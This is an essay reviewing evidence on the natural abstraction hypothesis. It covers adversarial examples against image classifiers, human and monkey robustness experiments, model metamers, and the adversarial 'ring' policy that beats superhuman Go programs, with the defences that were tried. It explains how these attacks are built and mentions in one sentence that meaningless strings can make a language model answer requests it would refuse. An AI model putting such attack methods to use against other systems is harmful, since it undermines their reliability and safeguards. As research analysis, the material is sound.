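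Wichmann and Geirhos don't count difficult photographs, ambiguous drawings and visual illusions as adversarial examples, even though people misjudge them. An illusion depends on a particular arrangement of shapes, whereas an attacker can start from almost any picture and choose in advance which wrong answer the model will give. Wichmann and Geirhos also give a reason to expect people to resist such attacks, which is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change to the pixels can't alter an object's outline much.

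The conjecture is unproven. Researchers can't get gradients from a human brain, so they have only been able to test people with attacks designed for other systems, while networks face attacks designed for them. A fairer comparison would need a model of the brain accurate enough to attack in its place.

### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They trained a robust network to predict the recordings, altered pictures to fool it, showed the monkey those pictures, and used the monkey's responses to improve the network. They did this for six days.

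They measured how far the worst change they could find moved each site's response, compared with how much that response normally varies between pictures. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation over ordinary pictures, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

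The budget $\epsilon$ limits the length of the change. It ranged from 1 to 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.73. In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two pictures were identical, and they detected a change of length 1 51 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

The monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. On average, a change of length 4 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally responds to its most preferred one. A change of length 10 made the response stronger than to any natural category, although the pictures usually looked nothing like the preferred category.

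These sites may be even more sensitive than the results show, because Guo and colleagues attacked an imperfect model of them. The effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the model improved. Animals may therefore seem more robust than they are, partly because researchers know so little about their brains, which is a reason for caution about the crocodile conjecture.

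Single sites in a monkey's visual system can be easy to manipulate, yet monkeys and people seem to recognise objects reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that either this reliability is an illusion or some later process corrects the errors of individual neurons. If there is such a process, fragile parts don't show that the whole system lacks a stable concept, so the result mostly weakens an argument that critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis might make. But this reasoning doesn't defend robust networks, because attackers can still change their final answers even though their units are already as stable as the monkey's. The important difference may be in how the brain combines its units, although 21 sites in one animal are limited evidence.

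### Attacks designed on robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closest to fooling people, by designing attacks on robust networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. Each change to a picture had an overall length of at most 30, and random changes of that length have little effect on people.

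Attacks designed on an ordinary network hardly affected people, but those designed on a network trained to withstand changes of length 3 affected them strongly. When the attack only had to push the network away from the correct answer, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When it aimed at a particular wrong animal, people named that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The method also succeeded 55 per cent of the time on arbitrary photographs from the internet. Giving people 100 or 800 milliseconds instead of 200 made little difference, so haste doesn't explain the effect.

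It is debatable whether this counts as fooling people, because a person who says "bird" has made no mistake if the altered picture really does look like a bird. The crocodile conjecture allows a change of at most 3.9 in length for a picture of this size, about an eighth of Gaziv and colleagues' largest budget. Guo and colleagues point out that budgets above 20 are large enough to change a person's answer by pasting in another object. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is enough to completely replace around 5 per cent of a picture, or a square about 52 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 picture.

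This objection does not affect the more important result, which is that the robust network could be used to find small changes that make a dog look like a bird to people. Blending in a photograph of the target animal had no effect on people within the same limit on the size of the change, so the network's changes were much more effective. The network had learned from labelled photographs and attacks on itself, without any data on how people respond to altered pictures. Its success is hard to explain unless the network and people respond to many of the same features.

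Robust networks seem to make mistakes in roughly the same directions as people, but after smaller changes to the picture. Pictures had to be changed about twice as much to alter people's answers as often as a robust network's. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, people also still recognised most of the attacked pictures that fooled the best robust network when changes were kept within the standard limit for small pictures.

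### Pictures that only a network recognises

Adversarial attacks show that networks respond to changes people ignore, but networks can also be insensitive to changes that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using much the same method that Nanda and colleagues used to compare networks. They adjusted random noise until a chosen stage of a network responded to the noise as it did to a natural picture. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for different mixtures of light that look like the same colour. They then asked people to choose which of 16 categories each metamer showed, so chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent.

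About 20 people took part in each experiment. They could recognise the metamers for a network's early stages, which discard little information. For the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance, and many of the images looked like static, although the network still gave them the same labels as the natural pictures. This pattern held for all five standard networks in the first experiment, including three of the four that had been best at predicting activity in the primate visual system. A network can therefore match a brain well on natural photographs and still classify images that look like static to people as familiar objects.

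Feather and colleagues then tried several changes that might have brought the networks closer to people:

- Five networks trained on larger datasets had late-stage metamers that were just as hard to recognise.
- Four networks trained without labels did little better, so labels aren't to blame.
- Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures.
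- Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't have this benefit.

Networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern. Metamers from their late stages sounded mostly like noise to people, and adversarial training again made the metamers easier to recognise.

Together with Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, this is strong evidence that adversarial training moves a network towards human perception. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that robust networks, unlike ordinary ones, turned static into a recognisable deer. But robustness does not guarantee similarity to human perception. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet. The version that smoothed its signals before shrinking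 them had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex.

Two networks can be equally easy to fool even when one is much closer to human perception, so vulnerability is a poor measure of how alien a network's concepts are. Metamers are a better test of whether a network lacks human concepts. The metamers of ordinary networks provide evidence that they do, and this evidence is arguably worse for the hypothesis than adversarial examples are, because someone who knows what a cat is might overlook a faint pattern in a photograph but should not accept static as a cat.

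Another result favours the hypothesis. People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks recognised them too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some things that neither people nor other networks ignore. If so, what the networks have in common is closer to human perception than any single network is, as one would expect if different learners converged on shared concepts but also picked up individual quirks.

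### Texture and shape

Other research examines which visible features networks use to classify images. In a 2019 experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos describe, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and nearly always identified it by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet classified the pictures by texture in 57.1 to 82.8 per cent of cases, depending on the architecture.

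This is a milder disagreement than the one over metamers. Wrinkled grey skin is a real sign of an elephant, and a network that relies on it is using a feature people also use, but giving it more weight than they do. Maxwell's useful version of the hypothesis allows for this, since texture and shape are both good ways to sort animals in photographs.

It is less clear where the human preference for shape comes from. Wichmann and Geirhos cite a study by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learned to tell unfamiliar objects apart. People kept using shape even when texture was the better guide, while networks did not. This suggests that people bring a preference for shape to the task rather than learning it from the pictures they are shown. The experiment fits a critic's claim that human concepts then depend on a human bias. It also fits a defender's reply that the bias reflects the world,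 because shape stays the same in poor light and helps an animal judge what it can grasp or climb, and photographs contain little of this information.

Texture also can't explain the other differences. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures with scrambled textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. These networks' metamers were as unrecognisable as those of networks trained on ordinary pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues compared attacks designed on a transformer with attacks designed on a convolutional network, and found a modest connection between a network's reliance on shape and how people perceived its attacks. The transformer relied slightly more on shape (46.9 against 41.7 per cent), and its attacks tended to follow the edges of objects. When people were asked which picture looked more like the target class, they chose the transformer's 10 to 13 percentage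 points more often than chance. The two networks differ in other ways too, so shape may not be the reason.

### Data, scale and adversarial training

It matters for the hypothesis *how* networks become more like people. If they do so simply by learning from more of the world, then the world is teaching them human concepts, as the hypothesis predicts. If they need larger networks, Olah's idea that middling models have confused concepts gains support. If only adversarial training works, people may have to supply an assumption that the data don't contain. The experiments give different answers for different kinds of likeness:

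| Comparison with people | Networks trained on much more data | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distorted pictures | Close to human | Particularly poor on rotated or low-contrast pictures |
| Preference for shape | Stronger in CLIP, but weaker than in people | Stronger, but weaker than in people |
| Recognisable late-stage metamers | Near chance | Much better, but short of natural pictures |
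| Resistance to small attacks | Some improvement | Large improvement, but people withstand about twice the change |

The strongest evidence that training data matters comes from a 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which Wichmann and Geirhos summarise. It covered 52 networks, 17 sets of altered pictures, such as noisy or blurred ones, and 90 people who completed more than 85,000 trials. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as accurate as people overall, and two were more accurate. Architecture made little systematic difference. These results support the hypothesis, because the networks had no information about which distortions people can see through.

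But equal accuracy can hide different mistakes. To detect this, Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how often two observers are right or wrong about the same pictures, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80 per cent of the time would coincide on 68 per cent of pictures by chance, so if they coincide on 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with each other. Training on more data had made the networks more accurate without making them err on the same pictures as people.

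The amount of data that networks need is also a problem for the hypothesis. Wichmann and Geirhos note that networks sometimes need more data than a person could encounter in a lifetime. People must therefore start with useful assumptions or learn more from what they see. Training networks on more photographs may not make up for this difference, because collections from the internet keep their biases as they grow. For instance, photographers tend to blur the background behind an animal, and a network can learn to detect the blur.

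Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier to recognise and the network harder to fool, but other changes help too. The version of AlexNet that smooths its signals was also harder to fool than the standard one, and Feather and colleagues report that some changes to architecture or training make metamers easier to recognise. A defender of the hypothesis could say that adversarial training adds only an assumption that any creature with noisy eyes would need. Feather and colleagues' control seems to count against this, since random noise of the same size didn't help. But the control isn't decisive, because Ford and colleagues showed that a weakness an attacker can exploit with a tiny change may appear in random noise only when the noise is many times larger. An animal with noisy enough eyes might therefore still learn what a network learns from adversarial training.

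Other kinds of learning might also bring networks closer to human perception. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became more robust when they learned several tasks at once, when they represented depth and separate objects, or when they had feedback connections like those in the brain. These findings help a defender of the hypothesis more than the success of adversarial training does, because people also use vision for many purposes in a three-dimensional world. However, greater robustness doesn't guarantee more recognisable metamers, so it is too early to conclude that these networks have more human-like concepts.

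Generative classifiers would make a good test. A generative classifier models what pictures of each class look like, rather than learning only to tell classes apart, and picks the class that makes a given picture most probable. It has to account for the whole animal, so a single faint pattern should affect its choice less. It could still be easy to fool, as the diffusion networks in Li and colleagues' experiments were when a simple classifier read labels from their representations. The comparison of 52 networks and the metamer experiments are also too old to show how the much larger models of 2026 would perform. Researchers could repeat Feather and colleagues' test on these models without any adversarial training. If people could recognise the late-stage metamers, learning about the world would have been enough to remove much of the difference from human perception that has so far remained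 despite more photographs and larger labelled datasets.

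## The Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

In the board game Go, the rules determine whether a group of stones is safe. A program is wrong to treat a group as safe if its opponent can capture it whatever the program does. An image classifier that disagrees with people about what counts as a cat may instead be using a different but reasonable concept, because no rule defines what a cat is.

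### What the rules settle

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play, and dead if its owner can't save it. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with fewer liberties usually loses, so players need to count liberties correctly. Some groups form a closed ring, often with enemy stones inside.

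Whether a group lives or dies therefore has a right answer, and a program can sometimes prove it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes proofs written as solution trees, which set out the best strategy move by move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives other reasons to expect robustness in Go. An attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit, whereas accuracy and robustness do conflict in image classification. The best programs also play far better on average than people do, so it is hard to dismiss them as mediocre learners with confused concepts.

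### How the attack works

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates from a board position which moves are good and who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses these estimates to search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

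Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the attacker, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more. The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the training, the next attacker found the ring strategy. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

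*Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which the attacker has some stones that look dead inside KataGo's area. From move 74, the attacker uses these stones to build an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it leads KataGo to form an isolated ring and gradually surrounds that ring. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

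These are the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. More search helps KataGo against the attack, but the attack's win rate at 10 million visits was measured over only 50 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent.

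The attacker wins without playing Go well. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, the novice Tony Wang beat it convincingly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the attacker, which chose its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to novices should win almost no games against programs this strong.

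Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. In Scientific American, KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

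### A cheap way to count liberties

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from February 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly passed information between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass totals from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the same liberties can be counted again as the totals go round.

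For example, suppose a line of 20 stones has 4 liberties, each liberty touching only one stone. Every stone can find the correct total by adding its own liberties to the totals arriving from the left and the right. Now suppose the line is bent into a ring, the outline of a 6-by-6 square, still with 4 liberties. After 19 rounds of passing totals between neighbors, a stone with no liberty of its own has received all 4 from the left and the same 4 from the right, so it counts 8. After 39 rounds, it counts 16. A program that counted this way would treat a ring as safe when it was about to be captured, and would play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

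KataGo's shortcut is almost always good enough. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings are common, but a few layers can recognise them directly. The forum post questions whether miscounting fully explains the losses, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replies that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner stones surrounded, KataGo's error consistently went away. He was over 70 per cent confident in the general explanation.

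Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing its activations on a ring with those on a position where changing one stone had broken the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training KataGo on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The channels would behave like this if they encoded an inflated liberty count, but they might also do so if they detected rings, and nobody seems to have established what they compute.

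*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero handles another common pattern, argues that a Go network ought to have a concept of liberties that works for groups of any size and shape. The attack makes this doubtful, but a wrong move doesn't prove that a network failed to find the right one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports chess positions in which a network's middle layers find the winning move, but its later layers replace it because of a learned preference for safety. Weakening that preference recovered most of the lost solutions. Something similar could happen in KataGo, although Wu's and Wang's results don't suggest it.

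### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. They later raised this share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

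Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. A transformer can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer, so it doesn't have to count liberties from neighbour to neighbour. The new program reached roughly the level of the best human players.

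New attackers beat all of these programs with rings, even when the programs used 65,536 visits:

| Program | Games a new ring attacker won |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each program faced a different attacker.

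The transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the main cause, although it may still make the problem worse. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolution with a transformer, which Tseng and colleagues call more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is the main cause. A program that only plays an opponent with the same habits is unlikely to explore unusual shapes, so it may never learn that its way of judging groups fails on rings.

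They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones and then can't take a stone back, because the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that changing the superko rule doesn't affect the network's predictions in these positions. The network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, but it seems to have learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters.

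A Go agent based on a language model also has trouble with liberties. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether the agent could tell if a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, which players call atari. The agent judged both positions correctly in only 14.6 per cent of 1,000 pairs where a local change altered the answer, and most often it answered "atari" to both. It was also less accurate with larger groups, perhaps because it lost track of their liberties. The study suggests that counting liberties over a large group is hard for more than one kind of network, but it doesn't show that this agent makes KataGo's mistake about rings.

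Strings of characters that mean nothing to people can also change how a language model behaves, for example by making it answer a request it would normally refuse. This is evidence that networks and people respond to different things in language, as well as in images and games. It is less clear evidence about any particular concept, because no rule determines the correct response to a meaningless string.

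### Whether KataGo nearly learned the right concept

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* treats the ring strategy as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Go has few basic concepts, and the post's author had been certain that strong programs would learn liberties and living groups robustly.

Critics in the online debate go further, arguing that if natural abstractions are roughly discrete, as Wentworth expects, a network shouldn't learn something that only approximates one. But KataGo seems to have learned a rule that is easier to compute than the true liberty count and matches it in nearly every game. If a flawed version of a concept is easier to learn than the concept itself, it is unclear what makes the concept natural. This error is also harder to excuse than reliance on hidden patterns in photographs, because those patterns help predict the label, while counting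 a liberty twice adds no information.

Defenders reply that KataGo nearly learned the natural concept and lacked only the rare games in which that concept and the simpler rule give different answers. They can also point out that Go players can describe the failure in ordinary terms, as misjudging large rings, and that Pelrine learned to exploit it from game records. If KataGo's concepts had little in common with human ones, its mistakes would probably be harder to understand.

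The two sides make different predictions about retraining. If KataGo relies on a shortcut and learns exceptions to it, training on some rings should protect it against those rings but not against different ones. If it only lacked examples, training on varied rings should teach it to count each liberty once, and so to handle rings of any size.

So far the results support the critics. In the nine-round experiment, about 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against an attacker, so rings were no longer rare. With enough search, KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but new attackers still found rings that beat it. People see only subtle differences between these rings and find them about equally hard to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned does not "appear to generalize smoothly" from one kind of ring to another.

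The critics' case is incomplete, though. Retraining made KataGo harder to exploit. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Wu also argues that rings come in a vast number of varieties, depending on their size, the state of the stones inside, and how many liberties each group has. Even professionals find some ordinary capturing races difficult. A retrained network might therefore count a ring's liberties correctly and still lose because it lacks other skills that rings require. It may also have trained on too few varieties of ring, since each round used a single attacker.

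A lack of examples doesn't explain why human players do better. Large, endangered rings are so rare that, by Wu's account, one makes the news when it occurs in a professional game. Yet amateurs handle them easily, and Tseng and colleagues note that novices can quickly learn to defend against the attack. People probably don't learn this from many games with rings. They already know how to count things without counting any twice, and they apply that to stones. KataGo's lack of a general way of counting may therefore matter more than its lack of examples, which would make it less surprising that extra rings helped so little.

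The ring strategy is little evidence against the weaker claim that learners agree on ordinary cases. Under Maxwell's useful version, the simple rule could even count as one of the good ways to judge a group, but only if a good way may fail in positions a weak player would get right.

Researchers could test the disagreement more directly by looking for a liberty count in KataGo's activations before and after retraining, on rings unlike any it had trained on. If the retrained network counted those liberties correctly but still lost, defenders of the hypothesis would have a much better case. If it still counted them twice, the retraining would have taught it only exceptions to a faulty rule.

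## What it takes to have a concept: arguments from philosophy and alignment

Suppose researchers found a correct liberty count inside KataGo, but KataGo still lost its ring-shaped groups of stones. The researchers would know what the program computes, but they could disagree about whether it has the concept of a liberty. There is more room for disagreement about networks trained on photographs, because no rulebook determines what they should learn.

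### Discoveries or artefacts

The relabelling experiment showed that patterns people can't see help predict what is in a photograph. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether these patterns belong to the things in the pictures or only to the way networks process pictures. He connects this question to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue".

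Something is grue if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two predict different colours after the date. Mentioning a date doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date or green after it) would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classification, which may be an accident of history. The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track.

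The natural abstraction hypothesis is a bolder answer, that the structure of the world makes "green" the better concept for any capable learner. Non-robust features are awkward for this answer because they also work on new cases, yet people don't notice them. Buckner points out that Quine's answer doesn't exclude them either. If evolution gave people only one of several useful sets of similarities, a network could start from another and do just as well. He speculates that networks that predict protein folding may already do this, using patterns that span the whole protein chain.

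But a useful pattern can still be an artefact. In Buckner's sense, an artefact predicts something, so it isn't noise, but it comes partly from the method of observation and isn't a feature of the object we want to track. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the lights are, but its shape depends as much on the lens. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraine auras only when he cycled through one particular forest in bright sun, so the auras predicted the forest without being a feature of it.

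His most technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9 per cent of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. If non-robust features are like this, larger networks of the same kind might not get rid of them.

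However, a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real, and they matter to other birds. Whether something is an artefact also depends on its purpose. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so in that film they are part of the intended image.

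### Telling them apart

Buckner proposes three kinds of test. One is to trace a pattern to its origin, as researchers did when image generators produced faint checkerboards. They found the cause in the spacing of one operation and could then correct it. Non-robust features have no such simple origin. Engstrom and colleagues argue that no single ingredient of ordinary training causes them, since changing only the training pictures made a network partly robust. But the training method could still be part of the cause, just as a lens is part of the cause of a flare even though removing the bright light would also get rid of it.

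Triangulation means investigating the same question with several independent methods and trusting what they agree on. The results for the hidden patterns are mixed. Networks with different architectures learn many of the same ones, but Li and colleagues found that the patterns mostly stop being useful when the training method changes. Triangulation is also difficult here because, as Buckner notes, researchers need to know what produces a pattern before they know what to vary.

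The last test is intervention. If a pattern is real, changing it should change something else. Medicine that stops the aura does nothing to the forest. This test is harder to apply to photographs, because drawing longer ears on a picture doesn't change the cat, even though ears are real. A fairer version would change the animal or the camera. A pattern belongs to the cat if it stays when a different camera photographs the same cat and changes when the cat's coat does.

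These answers affect the hypothesis differently. Patterns that resemble bird plumage would mean the world has useful abstractions that people lack, which Maxwell's useful version allows as long as there aren't too many. Patterns that resemble lens flare would be little evidence about the world's abstractions, but they would show that the network hasn't separated the world from the instrument that records it. Li and colleagues' results make the second reading more likely for many of the patterns, but it probably isn't right for all of them, because some seem to be fine details of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

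### Lacking a concept or applying it badly

Philosophers don't agree on what a concept is, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from what people can do with one. Someone who has a concept can decide fairly competently what it applies to and can use it to perform certain tasks. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition.

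Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts. Part of his evidence for the human ones comes from a method called TCAV. Researchers record a network's activations for pictures with and without, for example, the colour red, and find the direction that separates the two groups. They then test whether moving the activations along this direction changes the network's answers. In one ImageNet classifier, moving them towards red made the answer "fire engine" more likely, as seeing red would for a person. The method can mislead, because if all the basketballs in the sample pictures are orange, the direction meant to represent "basketball" may stand for "orange" instead. It also can't reveal concepts that people lack, since a researcher has to supply the examples.

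Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples show that networks often give features the wrong weight and misrepresent their role in the world. In a well-known attack, a classifier labels a panda a gibbon. Even if the network detects gibbon-like features in the altered fur, the animal's shape should outweigh them. Another attack gets a loan applicant classified as creditworthy by adding a pet bird to the application. Pet owners may repay loans more often, but buying a bird doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

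This is a milder charge than having alien concepts, because someone can have the right concepts of fur, shape and panda and still weigh them badly. But Freiesleben also guesses that, for prediction alone, the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do. If he is right, that is a problem even for Maxwell's useful version, which requires the number of good abstractions to be small. The relabelling experiment shows that some such concepts exist, but nobody has counted them.

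His idea that concepts come in degrees lets us say that the child has part of a concept, because we can say where her competence ends. We can't say in the same way that the network has most of the concept of a cat. An attacker can make an ordinary network fail with a tiny change to almost any picture it gets right, so there is no region of pictures, however familiar, where we could say that the network simply has the concept.

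### The forged coin

A shopkeeper can accept a forged coin and still have the concept of a coin. She knows that coins come from a mint and that a perfect copy made in a garage isn't one. If someone shows her that the coin is too light, she concludes that it is fake, without revising her concept of a coin. A defender of the hypothesis could say that an adversarial image that a network misclassifies as a dog is likewise a forgery, which exploits how the network detects dogs rather than its concept of a dog.

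The comparison between adversarial examples and counterfeit coins fails because a forger has to copy the features that people rightly use to recognise coins, whereas an attacker who alters a picture of a cat leaves its ears, whiskers and outline alone. A closer match would be a shopkeeper who mistakes a button for a coin because of a scratch that no one else can see. Her mistake would make us wonder which features she had been using to recognise coins all along.

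The shopkeeper can also distinguish what a coin looks like from what it is, because she knows about mints, weights and the law. Buckner reports that Zhou and Firestone suspect that networks lack this distinction, and adds that nobody built it in or trained them to draw it. A plain classifier has only the picture's appearance to use. It can't detect that a picture is misleading, because it has no other information about dogs that could contradict its answer.

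Comparing a classifier with a whole person may be unfair. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack M. Davis, argues that human vision alone doesn't cope with unfamiliar situations either, and that people cope by reflecting, experimenting and talking to one another, which no single part of the brain could do. This is a good reason to expect more from systems that can check their first impressions, but it doesn't explain why people still recognise a cat in a picture altered to fool a classifier. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, attacks designed on an ordinary network hardly affected people, even though they saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds and so had little time to reflect.

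### Whether any abstraction is natural

So far the dispute has assumed that the category "cat" exists independently of any network that might learn it. *Abstractions are not Natural* denies this and argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", people who have never seen a laptop don't have the concept of one, and no amount of teaching would get a tarantula to grasp "Bulgaria".

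The concepts a program uses can depend on its goal and on how long it is allowed to be. Suppose a program plays a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If the program has to be short, it will probably group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". If it can be any length, it may store a separate rule for every square. If the goal is instead a white border around a black middle, a short program will use "border" and "middle". Guaranteeing that minds converge on the same concepts therefore seems to require similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which brings the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

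One commenter accepts only the requirement of similar surroundings. The commenter argues that different senses merely delay convergence, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but came to use both concepts once they were capable enough. Different goals and limits shouldn't matter either, as long as they reward general-purpose ability, and a failure to converge across such goals and limits would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. Another commenter put both players of the grid game on the same board, where each needs the other's concepts to predict its moves.

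Soto (2024) put a similar challenge to Wentworth himself in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto suggested that pressure, a useful summary of a gas for anyone who cares about engines or weather, would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particle. Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary, because nobody could predict the particle's position any better than those quantities allow.

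His reason is chaos, which he explains with billiard balls in the podcast interview AXRP *15* (2022). Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's direction. If errors in position grew at the same rate, an initial error of one nanometre would reach about 7 centimetres after 26 collisions. An observer without perfect instruments therefore loses all information about the gas except a few stable quantities, regardless of what the observer wants.

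Soto replied that this makes abstractions depend on the observer's instruments. Wentworth agreed, but he expects the dependence to fade in generally intelligent systems. He compares their situation to a game in which players learn the winning condition only near the end. A good player spends the early part gathering information and tools that would help with almost any goal, and so learns many abstractions and how to pick up new ones when needed. Soto found this plausible but wanted to know how much convergence to expect in practice.

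A commenter on Soto's post objected that the world limits which summaries are good. We could define the centre of America as the point with half the population on either side, but hardly anything else depends on that point, while a great deal depends on pressure. Soto replied that the same problem remains, because "a great deal" has to mean a great deal that someone cares about.

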